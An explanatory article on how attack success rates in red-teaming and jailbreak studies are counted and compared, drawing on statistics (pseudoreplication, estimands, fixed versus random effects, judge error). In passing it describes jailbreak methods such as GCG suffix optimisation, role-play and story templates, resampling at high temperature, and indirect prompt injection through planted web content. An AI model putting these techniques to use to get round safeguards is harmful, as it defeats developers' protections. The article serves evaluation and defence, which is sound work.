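# What to count as one independent observation in red-teaming and jailbreak success rates

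## What is counted in an attack success rate?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. In its glossary, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour. With a language model, this mostly means writing text that leads the model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent. A jailbreak is an attack in which the system's user writes prompts meant to get round the restrictions on its output, such as its refusal of harmful requests. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead plants instructions in material that the system will read while it works, such as a web page.

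Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that people use ASRs to claim that one model is more vulnerable than another, that a safety fix worked, or that a new attack beats an old one. They think the name is misleading because, in the jailbreak studies they examine, the ASR is the share of goals met, where a goal is a harmful request, and a study may have attacked each request many times. To use an ASR, a reader therefore has to find out what the researchers divided by.

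### Attackers and attempts

The target model is the language model, or system built on one, under attack. An attempt is one prompt or whole conversation that receives a single score. The behaviour is the harmful output the attacker wants, such as one item on a benchmark's list. The strategy is the kind of attack, such as role play or a fixed template into which the tester inserts each request.

Some attackers are paid testers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who chose their own topics. At each turn, the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). An attempt in this dataset is therefore a whole conversation, usually of one to four turns,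 with two chances per turn to elicit a harmful reply. The dataset contains 38,961 attempts, and about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, but the paper's table gives an overall ASR of 12.7%. That figure must be based on some other unit or on an average of separate rates.

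A later competition, also on AI agents (models that act through software tools), shows how such a gap can arise. The 464 participants in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) could try an attack, read the agent's response, and then decide whether to request a verdict, so they had little reason to request one for an attack that had visibly failed. The paper calls each try a chat and each request for a verdict a submission. After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate is therefore 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. The paper uses "attempt" to mean a chat, but if an attempt must have a score, only submissions qualify.

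Prizes also affect which attempts people make. The human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) paid the top seven competitors between $250 and $8,000. It also paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a rival could take that money by finding a shorter one. Such a rule gives people a reason to keep trimming a prompt that already works, which would fill a log with close variants of one discovery.

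In automated studies, the attacker is a program, sometimes another language model, that generates or rewrites prompts. The number of attempts then depends heavily on what the experimenters count as an attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine an experiment in which an optimisation method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient altered a string of text added to each harmful request over 500 steps. The experimenters then generated and scored one response, using the final string. They counted this as one attempt, but another team could have scored a response to every intermediate version and reported up to 500 attempts.

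### The judge

A person, a rule that searches for certain words, or a language model may judge whether a response counts as a success. Ganguli and colleagues used the attackers' own ratings and, separately, a model that scored how harmless the conversation was. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the test environment scored entries automatically but applied two standards. A human competitor succeeded only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, while the paper's automated attacks succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task, whether or not it completed the user's.

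Changing the judge can reverse which of two models looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the ASR was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

They also give the arithmetic behind such distortions. Let α be the true probability that an attack succeeds. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. For a single scored response per request, the expected rate is

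expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose α is 0.5 for two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If it accepts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures on one model, the expected ASR is 0.60. If it accepts 76% and 16% on the other, the expected ASR is 0.46. The models are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet the rates differ by 14 percentage points. More attempts would not remove that gap, because it comes from the judge's errors.

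### Levels of grouping

Every scored outcome belongs to several groups at once, defined by the attacker, the strategy, the behaviour sought and the exact prompt. Responses and ratings add two further levels below the prompt. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and compliance the next, and a tester may collect many responses to it. A language model acting as judge may also rate the same response differently on a second reading. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies both kinds of variation together, and cites work by Schwinn and colleagues in which such judges did on average only slightly better than a coin flip on adversarial safety tests. Rating one response repeatedly may make its score more reliable, but the extra ratings don't count as additional attacks.

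Statisticians call a group of observations that share something a cluster. Clusters can be nested or crossed. Attempts are nested in attackers if each attempt belongs to only one attacker. Attackers and behaviours are crossed if several attackers each try the same set of behaviours.

| Levels | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and attackers | Nested | Each conversation in the dataset of Ganguli and colleagues has one crowdworker |
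| Attackers and behaviours | Crossed | Competition entrants work from one shared list of behaviours |
| Responses and prompts | Nested | Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to a prompt under each setting of the model |
| Prompts and model settings | Crossed | They ran the same 100 prompts under all 49 settings |

If many entrants try the same behaviours, an analyst can separate the entrant's effect on success from the behaviour's. The 2022 crowdworkers picked their own topics, so a worker with many successes may have been skilful or may have picked easy topics.

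### Why repeated attempts tell less

Two attempts are independent if knowing the outcome of one doesn't change the expected outcome of the other. Suppose half of all attackers succeed on 60% of their attempts and half never succeed, so the average success rate is 30%. If two randomly chosen attackers each try once, the first one's success leaves the second one's chance at 30%. But if one randomly chosen attacker tries twice and the first attempt succeeds, that attacker must be in the skilled half, so the second attempt has a 60% chance of success. If the first attempt fails, the chance for the second drops to about 17%. The first attempt has already provided much of the information about the population that the second could provide. If the same person makes a thousand attempts, the observed rate will settle near 60% or stay at zero, and further attempts will not bring it to the population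 average of 30%.

An easy behaviour has the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without violating any reasonable reading of its provider's policy. Without a jailbreak, the tested models' first responses counted as successes on 31% to 52% of the set, and on 80% to 94% in certain categories. Ten successes on the dating-app request show that this one request is easy, but they are much weaker evidence about the model than ten successes on unrelated requests would be.

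A thousand attempts by one attacker against one model are the right data for estimating how often that attacker breaks that model, provided the attacker is not learning along the way. They become misleading when an analyst treats them as a thousand pieces of evidence about attackers in general.

### Pseudoreplication

That error is called pseudoreplication, a term Hurlbert (1984) introduced in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* with an example about rotting leaves. A researcher wants to know whether maple leaves decompose at different rates at depths of one metre and ten metres in a lake, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A statistical test may well find a difference between the two spots, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. In Hurlbert's terms, the measure of error is suited only to a hypothesis about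 locations, but the researcher used it to test one about depths.

Collecting more data of the same kind makes this worse. Hurlbert worked out a case in which a herbicide has no effect on beetles, but one half of a field starts with 52 beetles per square metre and the other with 50. An experimenter who sprays one half and compares samples from the two will wrongly find an effect 6% of the time with three samples per half, and 88% of the time with 300. If the experimenter instead assigns the herbicide at random among many small plots, the false positive rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

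Hurlbert's example closest to red teaming concerns the sex ratio of trapped voles, with two plots under each of two conditions. Males make up 63% and 56% of the catch in the plots under one condition, and 60% and 43% under the other. The last plot supplies 227 of the 252 animals caught under its condition. Pooling all the animals gives 61% against 44%, which is significant by the usual test. Averaging the plots gives 59.5% against 51.5%, and a single odd plot accounts for most of that difference. Hurlbert has four objections to pooling. The pooled animals are not all independent, because many come from the same plot. Pooling discards the variation between plots, which is the only guide to how much plots differ by chance. It silently changes the unit of the experiment from the plot to the animal. It also gives the most weight to the plot with the most captures, though the number of captures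 has no bearing on the question. All four objections apply to a pooled ASR offered as a fact about attackers, with attackers in place of plots and attempts in place of voles.

Hurlbert surveyed ecological field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 48 of the 101 that had used inferential statistics. He did not claim that the mistake was new. R. A. Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, had made it in a potato trial published in 1923. In *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (1993), Hurlbert recalled a reviewer who saw nothing new in the manuscript, but by then biologists and statisticians had widely adopted the term. Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, grant that the idea drew attention to important concerns, but complain that it became a highly influential doctrine with very little critical analysis. Their complaint is a fair warning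 against dismissing any study with repeated measurements as pseudoreplication. Hurlbert himself recommended taking several samples per plot to get a more precise estimate for that plot, and objected only to counting them as several plots.

The term is now used in AI evaluation. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) uses the task as its unit and warns that running four models on three tasks does not give twelve independent observations, because the four runs of each task share that task's structure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model behave badly in other areas, groups its data by prompt for the same reason. For one of its measurements, treating every row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. The paper notes that this error is hard to spot because the estimate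 doesn't change and only the margin of uncertainty shrinks.

### An example log

The following invented log has the lopsided shape of many real ones. Four attackers go after five behaviours on one target model.

| Attacker | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 32 |

Between them they break three of the five behaviours at least once.

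The overall success rate is 32 out of 100, but attacker A made most of the attempts and scored nearly all the successes, so it is not obvious what the rate measures. It might describe attempts like these, attackers like these four, or the behaviours they were trying to elicit. The rate is also uncertain because the hundred attempts came from only four people, and another four might have produced a very different total.

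## Which question does each way of counting answer?

An analyst can take at least four success rates from the log of attackers A to D, all of them calculated correctly.

| Rate | Calculation | Result | Who counts most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 32 of 100 attempts | 32% | Attacker A, with 60 of the 100 attempts |
| Average of the attackers' own rates | (50% + 10% + 0% + 0%) ÷ 4 | 15% | Nobody: each attacker counts for a quarter |
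| Attackers who ever succeeded | 2 of 4 attackers | 50% | Nobody, but persistent attackers have more chances |
| Behaviours ever broken | 3 of 5 behaviours | 60% | Each behaviour counts for a fifth, but the strongest attacker largely decides which ones fall |

The 32% is useful to someone who expects future attempts to come in the same mix as the logged ones. If people like A send 60% of the hostile messages to a company's chatbot, the company can expect about a third of all hostile messages to work. If A had made twice as many attempts with the same success rate, the figure would have been 39%, even though no attacker was more skilful, and without A it would have been 5%.

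The 15% is the chance of success if someone picks an attacker at random and then picks one of that attacker's attempts at random. It describes the typical attacker, and it would stay the same if A made twice as many attempts with the same success rate. But C's ten attempts count as much as A's sixty, so luck in a short record affects the result more.

The 50% figure matters when a single success does the damage, as when an attacker wants one secret out of a system. It treats A's 30 successes and B's two as equal. It also doesn't separate skill from persistence. B succeeded on two of twenty attempts, and a person with a 10% chance on each attempt would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. C and D stopped after ten failures, so they may be no less skilled than B.

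A developer who wants to know which harmful outputs a determined group can obtain at all would look at the 60%. A behaviour counts as broken if anyone succeeds once, so the weaker attackers hardly affect this figure. B's two successes cover at most two behaviours, so without A the group would have broken at most 40%.

A rate computed from a log estimates a quantity in a wider population that the analyst wants to learn about, such as the success rate of a typical attacker. This quantity is called the estimand. Anyone who divides successes by attempts has chosen an estimand, even if they never name it.

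The choice of what to count can change how far apart two models appear. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a competition in which entrants succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 chats with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and in 8.5% of about 19,600 chats with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. They broke 13 of 37 behaviours on Opus and all 37 on Gemini, less than a threefold difference. The success rate per chat suits a company worried about how often an attack gets through, and the share of behaviours broken suits one that must rule out particular harms.

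A count of broken behaviours also cannot rank models once entrants have broken every behaviour on every model. This happened in the larger competition that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes, so the organisers ranked the models by successes per user session.

In other tests, each person is one observation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bug-bounty programme in which 183 participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a guarded model. A participant succeeded only by getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden queries on a list. Someone who got nine would have counted as a failure, but would have scored 90% if each query had been counted separately.

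### Weighting by attempt or by attacker

Medical statisticians face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a hypothetical trial with three clusters of 10 people and three clusters of 100. The treatment effect is 5 in the small clusters and 1 in the large ones, so the average effect is 1.4 per person and 3 per cluster. They would average over patients when evaluating a hospital programme to reduce deaths, because that gives the effect on the population. They think an average over doctors may also be of interest for a programme to stop doctors prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, because it is trying to change doctors' habits.

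Another statistical review, *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, makes the same distinction between the population of all members and the population of typical members. A typical member is one drawn at random from a randomly chosen cluster. In red teaming, the 32% describes all attempts and the 15% describes typical attempts.

The two averages differ when the number of attempts is related to success, a situation that statisticians call informative cluster size. If attacker i makes nᵢ attempts with success rate pᵢ, then

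per-attempt rate − average attacker rate = covariance of nᵢ and pᵢ ÷ average nᵢ.

The covariance measures how far attackers' numbers of attempts and success rates rise and fall together. In the log, attackers average 25 attempts and a success rate of 0.15, and the product of those averages is 3.75. Multiplying each attacker's attempts by their success rate gives their number of successes, which averages 8. The covariance is the difference between 8 and 3.75, or 4.25. Dividing it by 25 gives 0.17, the gap between 32% and 15%. If the attackers' success rates had been unrelated to how much they tried, the gap would have been zero, even if some attackers had made far more attempts than others.

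There are good reasons to expect the number of attempts an attacker makes to be related to their success rate. Kahan and colleagues point out that clusters with better results may also be better at recruiting participants. Attackers who succeed may also keep going, especially for money, and the prizes in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* partly rewarded the total number of successful breaks. The relationship can also be negative, if attackers stop as soon as they succeed.

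If the same attackers make the same numbers of attempts on two target models, a comparison between the models is safer than either model's rate alone. Suppose each attacker's success rate is ten percentage points lower on the second model. The average over attempts and the average over attackers then both fall by ten points. The two averages give different gaps between the models only if the change in an attacker's success rate is related to how many attempts that attacker makes.

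Open competitions don't guarantee this, because entrants choose which models to attack. A skilled attacker might succeed half the time on either of two models, and a weaker one a tenth of the time. If the skilled attacker makes 80 of the 100 attempts on the first model and 20 of the 100 on the second, and the weaker one makes the rest, the per-attempt rates are 42% and 18%, even though the two models are equally vulnerable to each attacker. To limit this problem, the organisers of the prompt injection competition hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each entrant. They found that most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers. They still warn that effort was uneven, that a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence, and that readers should not take the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

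A more complex analysis still involves a choice of weights. Kahan and colleagues show that the mixed-effects model, a standard regression for grouped data, weights clusters differently from either average, so its estimate can be wrong for both when cluster size is informative.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues apply similar reasoning to jailbreak studies in a NeurIPS 2025 position paper. They begin with a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures accurately describe the patients in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is also making a claim about future patients, and assuming that three-year survival is a sensible measure of "better". If the figure for one treatment had been two-year survival, nobody would accept the comparison,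 however many patients were in the trial. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of ASRs often have this fault.

One way to make the estimand explicit is to define a threat model with three parts, (s, D, C). The criterion s correctly determines whether a response is a success. D is the distribution from which harmful requests come, and C is the set of attack conditions, including the attacker's resources, information and constraints. Researchers must also decide how to combine several attempts at one request into a single verdict. Together these choices define a population quantity α, the attack success probability. An actual test uses a fallible judge in place of s and a finite list of requests in place of D.

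They then give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two values of α be quantities worth comparing. Measurement validity requires that each ASR be a sound measurement of its α. Uneven judge errors and harmless requests such as the one about dating apps both violate measurement validity.

Their definitions treat requests as random draws but hold the attacker fixed. That works when the attacker is a program that anyone can run again. A test with human attackers also needs a distribution of attackers, which raises the weighting question again. The estimate of α is 15% if every attacker in the log is equally likely to be the next one, and 32% if each attacker's chance of being next is proportional to the number of attempts they made.

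### One response, many responses and many attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues list several quantities that researchers have all called ASR. In the table, x is a request drawn from D, L(x) is the target model's response to it, and s equals 1 if the response is a success and 0 otherwise. A transformation τ changes the request, for example by placing it in a role-play template, and T is a set of transformations. Pr is a probability over the choice of request and the randomness in the model's responses.

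| Name | Estimand |
|---|---|
| One-shot | Pr[ s(L(x)) = 1 ] |
| Top-1 of K | Pr[ max over k = 1, …, K of s(L(x)ₖ) = 1 ], where L(x)ₖ is the k-th response |
| Top-1 over transformations | Pr[ max over τ in T of s(L(τ(x))) = 1 ] |
| Best universal attack | max over τ in T of Pr[ s(L(τ(x))) = 1 ] |

Both Top-1 rates take the maximum of several scores, so they count a request as broken after a single success (a score of 1). Top-1 of K applies to someone who sends the same request K times. Top-1 over transformations applies to someone who tries every template in a collection on each request. The best universal rate applies to someone who must use one template for every request, as a novice might after copying a jailbreak from a forum.

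The last two rows differ only in whether the maximum over templates is taken before or after averaging over requests. Suppose there are four requests and two templates, and the first template always breaks only requests one and two while the second always breaks only three and four. Each template succeeds on half the requests, so the best universal rate is 50%. Every request is broken by at least one template, so the Top-1 rate is 100%. The Top-1 rate is never lower than the best universal rate, and adding templates cannot reduce it.

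Researchers also have to decide which requests to use when picking the best template. Testing the chosen template on a separate set of requests gives a fair estimate of its success rate on new ones. Reporting its rate on the same requests used to pick it tends to overstate its success, because the choice partly reflects luck. For example, if ten templates each succeed on any request with probability 20%, independently of one another, the highest rate among them on 50 requests will be about 29% on average. Chouldechova and colleagues define this same-request version separately. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting how far an attack's best variant departs from the average of its variants.

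The names of metrics in published papers are little help in telling which question a rate answers. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for a rate that allows a different attack on each request, while Yu and colleagues, who introduced the GPTFuzzer attack, use it for the success rate of the best single template. Chouldechova and colleagues also reviewed the literature and often found that the definition of ASR was ambiguous and that the published code did not include its computation. Readers usually cannot resolve the ambiguity afterwards unless the researchers logged every attempt in detail.

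### The best of 392 responses against one

The paper's main case study is Generation Exploitation, an attack by Huang and colleagues that varies the settings controlling how randomly the target model chooses its words, while leaving the request unchanged. Huang and colleagues used 49 settings and drew eight responses under each, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate judge decided whether it was a success. They compared this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the 500-step method from the earlier example, which got one scored response per request. On Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 13B Chat, the ASRs were 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and Huang and colleagues concluded that their own method was more effective.

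The 0.89 is in effect a Top-1 of 392, while the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. With 392 independent tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using 392 of the 500 intermediate strings it produced.

The two conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison but not always necessary, because extra tries can only help an attack. If GCG had scored 0.95 with one response and Generation Exploitation had scored 0.89 with the best of 392, on the same requests and with an accurate judge, GCG would have been the stronger attack on those requests. In fact, Generation Exploitation scored higher, so the result doesn't show whether it was the better attack or just had more tries.

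Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting to find out what the settings themselves contributed. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature is the main control on randomness), while the Top-1 of 49 rate rose as randomness increased.

This happened because more randomness changed how success was spread over requests. It lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to a little above. In the extreme case where a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, both the one-shot rate and the Top-1 of 49 rate are 20%. If every request instead succeeds a fifth of the time, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but the Top-1 of 49 rate is almost 100%. On the smaller 7B chat model, the one-shot rate did rise more clearly with temperature, so the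 settings may have had some effect of their own there.

The last part of the case study is about how much elaborate jailbreaks add to plain repetition. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and counted a request as broken if any of roughly 50 attempts succeeded, but they gave their baseline, the unmodified request, only one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat and drew 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0. The Top-1 of 50 rate was 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 (±0.04) on that model, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

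The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so they don't show that the best jailbreak adds only five percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge this, though they expect the judges to agree on most responses. Also, some of the 160 requests were not really harmful, which makes a high rate easier to reach by any method. The temperature of 2.0 is also very high, and a model at that setting may produce garbled text that a judge mistakes for compliance. Still, the experiment does show that a jailbreak given 50 chances should be compared with a baseline that also gets 50.

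*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on three small open models using 50 harmful requests. On one of them, Vicuna 7B, an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, but it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the story attack was given five responses per request and the rewriting attack was cut to a single search of up to five rounds, the story attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. These models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how easily anyone can break a current one, but the counting problem remains.

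Some of that reversal may come from losing the separate searches, each with its own starting point, as well as from having fewer responses. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole experiment and do not claim statistical significance. But rankings can change even when both attacks are allowed the same number of calls to the target model. In *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one attack had a success rate of 60.5% and another 43.5% with five calls per request. With a hundred calls, the first reached 91.5% and the second 96.0%.

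Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the test of plain resampling at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response per request, none of the 50 unmodified requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 50% according to a language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing the responses were, 100% according to a judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, and about 42% in an informal check by hand. Some of the responses were incoherent, which supports the worry about the 0.83, but the effect of repetition is still large under the stricter judge. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that every study state whether its ASR counts individual responses or requests with at least one success.

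### When the per-attempt rate is enough

Anyone can recompute the plain per-attempt rate from two totals, and it needs no statistical model of how attackers or behaviours vary. It also doesn't automatically rise with more testing. In the prompt injection competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to chats on every model, so the per-chat rate stayed fairly steady, but the number of broken behaviours could only go up as entrants kept trying.

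The per-attempt rate works best in a fixed and balanced design. If every attacker makes ten attempts at each of five behaviours, the per-attempt rate equals both the average of the attackers' rates and the average of the behaviours' rates, because every attacker and every behaviour supplies the same number of attempts. An automated benchmark that sends each request on a list once, through one template chosen beforehand, has this form, and its per-attempt rate is a one-shot rate for that template. Even in a balanced design, attempts by the same attacker tend to resemble each other, which affects the margin of error.

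When attackers make different numbers of attempts, an analyst can calculate both the success rate across all attempts and the average of the attackers' individual rates. If the two figures are close, the choice of weights matters little for that dataset. If they are as far apart as 32% and 15%, readers need both.

Stopping after a success causes more trouble because it distorts both averages. Suppose half of all attackers succeed on 50% of their attempts and the other half succeed on 5%, so the average attacker's true rate is 27.5%. If everyone stops at the first success or after 20 failures, the skilled attackers make two attempts each on average, and the weaker ones make almost 13. Most of the logged attempts therefore come from the weaker group, and the per-attempt rate in a large log is only 11%.

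Averaging the attackers' own rates doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt and stops has a recorded rate of 100%. In the example, enough attackers do this to bring the average to about 42%. Even without a model of the stopping rule, the analyst can report the share of attackers who succeed within 20 attempts, which is 82% in the example. Stopping after a first success doesn't change whether an attacker succeeded, so the analyst can estimate this share correctly from the log.

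## Are the attackers, strategies and behaviours a fixed list or a sample?

Suppose a red team tries 100 harmful behaviours on a model and reports an ASR of 26%. If the claim is only about those 100 behaviours, their selection adds no uncertainty, because a repeat of the test would use the same ones. But if the claim is about harmful requests of this kind, a repeat could use 100 others, and the rate would change with them. Statisticians call units fixed if every repeat would use the same ones, and random if each repeat would draw new ones. The same choice applies to attackers and strategies, and one test can combine fixed and random units, for instance a fixed list of behaviours and a random set of attackers.

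### Benchmark and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) names the two quantities for ordinary benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. If we count successful attacks instead of correct answers, benchmark accuracy becomes the ASR on the listed behaviours, and generalized accuracy becomes the ASR across the wider population of behaviours that the list represents.

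Suppose a test makes m independent attempts at each of n behaviours, and let pᵢ be the chance that an attempt at behaviour i succeeds. The estimate is the same for both quantities, successes divided by nm, but its variance is not:

fixed list: average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ nm

wider population: variance of pᵢ between behaviours ÷ n + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ nm.

The variance of a single attempt at behaviour i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging over nm attempts divides it by nm. The extra term for the wider population reflects chance in which behaviours are on the list. It doesn't contain m, so only adding more behaviours can reduce it.

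To estimate the standard error (the square root of the variance) for the wider population, an analyst divides the standard deviation of the behaviours' observed success rates by √n. This covers both terms of the variance. For the fixed list, the analyst computes r(1 − r) ÷ (m − 1) for each behaviour, where r is its observed rate, adds up the results, divides by n² and takes the square root. That calculation needs at least two attempts per behaviour. With only one, an analyst can't tell from the log whether 26 behaviours always succeed and 74 never do, or every behaviour succeeds 26% of the time. A repeat would give exactly the same ASR in the first case, but the ASR could change in the second.

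NIST illustrates the difference with results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The simple method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### Two models on the same list

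In the following invented test, two models face the same 100 behaviours, with ten attempts at each.

| Number of behaviours | Successes at each, model X | Successes at each, model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 15 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 65 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ASR over all 1,000 attempts | 26% | 22% |

This calculation treats the list as fixed. Every observed rate r is 0.9 or 0.1, so r(1 − r) is 0.09 and each behaviour contributes 0.09 ÷ 9 = 0.01. Summing over the 100 behaviours and dividing by 100² gives each model a variance of 0.0001, or a standard error of one percentage point. The variance of the gap between the models is the sum of their two variances, so the gap has a standard error of 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the four-point gap runs from 1.2 to 6.8 points, so X is the more vulnerable model on this list.

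To estimate the gap in the wider population, the analyst calculates the gap on each behaviour. It is +0.8 on 20 behaviours, −0.8 on 15 and zero on the rest. These gaps have a standard deviation of 0.47, which divided by √100 gives a standard error of 4.7 points and an interval from about −5 to 13 points. Another hundred behaviours from the same population might easily have included 15 on which X is weak and 20 on which Y is weak, which would have made Y look worse.

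If the testers had made a hundred attempts at each behaviour and seen the same rates, the fixed-list standard error would have fallen to 0.4 points, while the standard error that treats the behaviours as a sample would have stayed at 4.7. To halve the 4.7, they would have needed about 400 behaviours.

The usual variance formula for a proportion, ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ number of attempts, is wrong for both the fixed list and the wider population. For model X it gives a standard error of 1.4 points, but the correct figure is 1.0 for the fixed list and 3.2 for the wider population. The formula adds the variation between behaviours to the variation within them and divides the sum by 1,000, as if the test had drawn a new behaviour for every attempt.

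The interval also depends on whether the analysis uses the gap between the two models on each behaviour. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons whenever models are tested on the same items, because pairing controls for item difficulty. Pairing narrows the interval when the same behaviours are hard to elicit from both models. In the invented test, pairing widens the interval because the two models are weak on different behaviours. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated samples would give 4.3 points instead of 4.7.

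### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists disputed the same question half a century ago. Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised how his colleagues used statistics in experiments on language. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. One experimenter believes that people do better at some task with nouns than with verbs, and another believes the opposite. In fact, there is no difference. Each experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. By luck, the first draws slightly easier nouns and the second slightly easier verbs, so with enough participants both get a statistically significant result. Both results are true of the words tested, but the experimenters are wrong to assume that any other words would have given the same result.

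Ball and colleagues then measured how much such details matter to a language model. They asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often "mango" appeared in random lists of 20 words, and ran 500 trials in each condition. GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time, with a conventional margin of error of about 4.4 points. Accuracy rose to 76.2% when they put the list before the question, and fell to 29.6% when they kept the original order but replaced "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra". They conclude that the conventional margin is a lower bound if the result also depends on choices that the experimenter held constant. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds a similar error in studies that take one response as typical of a prompt.

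A jailbreak template is also one wording among many, so a precise ASR for a single role-play template is weak evidence about role play in general. An estimate of the ASR for role play in general has an extra term in its variance, which is the variance between templates divided by the number of templates. If templates' ASRs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average ASR across ten templates has a standard error of at least 6.3 points, however many behaviours the testers try with each.

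An analyst can treat some parts of a test as random and others as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats test items and prompt wordings as random because he wants conclusions about all the items and prompts that someone might have drawn. He treats judge models as fixed because evaluators usually choose them deliberately, and temperature as fixed because it is more like a dose than a sample. In his simulations, 95% intervals that ignored variation from prompts and judges missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, since extra items don't reduce that variation. His own intervals allow for new judges and temperatures, which made them too wide when the question concerned only a fixed panel. In that case, they contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

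### When nobody drew the list at random

Schuurman (2011), in seminar slides on the work of Raaijmakers and colleagues, sets out a reply to Clark. Treating items as random assumes that someone sampled them, which experimenters seldom do. Researchers also often match items across the conditions they compare, which removes much of the variation that worried Clark. Careful matching lets them analyse the results by participant alone. R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* accepts this only in part, because a design that restricts the pool of items also restricts the conclusions to that pool. The abstract of *A Further Look at the "Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"* (2003) reports that researchers were still confused about the right analysis 30 years after Clark.

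Comparisons of target models are often perfectly matched, since both models face the same behaviours. This cancels out the variation in difficulty that the models share. It doesn't help with models X and Y, which have different weaknesses, so the R-bloggers objection applies to them.

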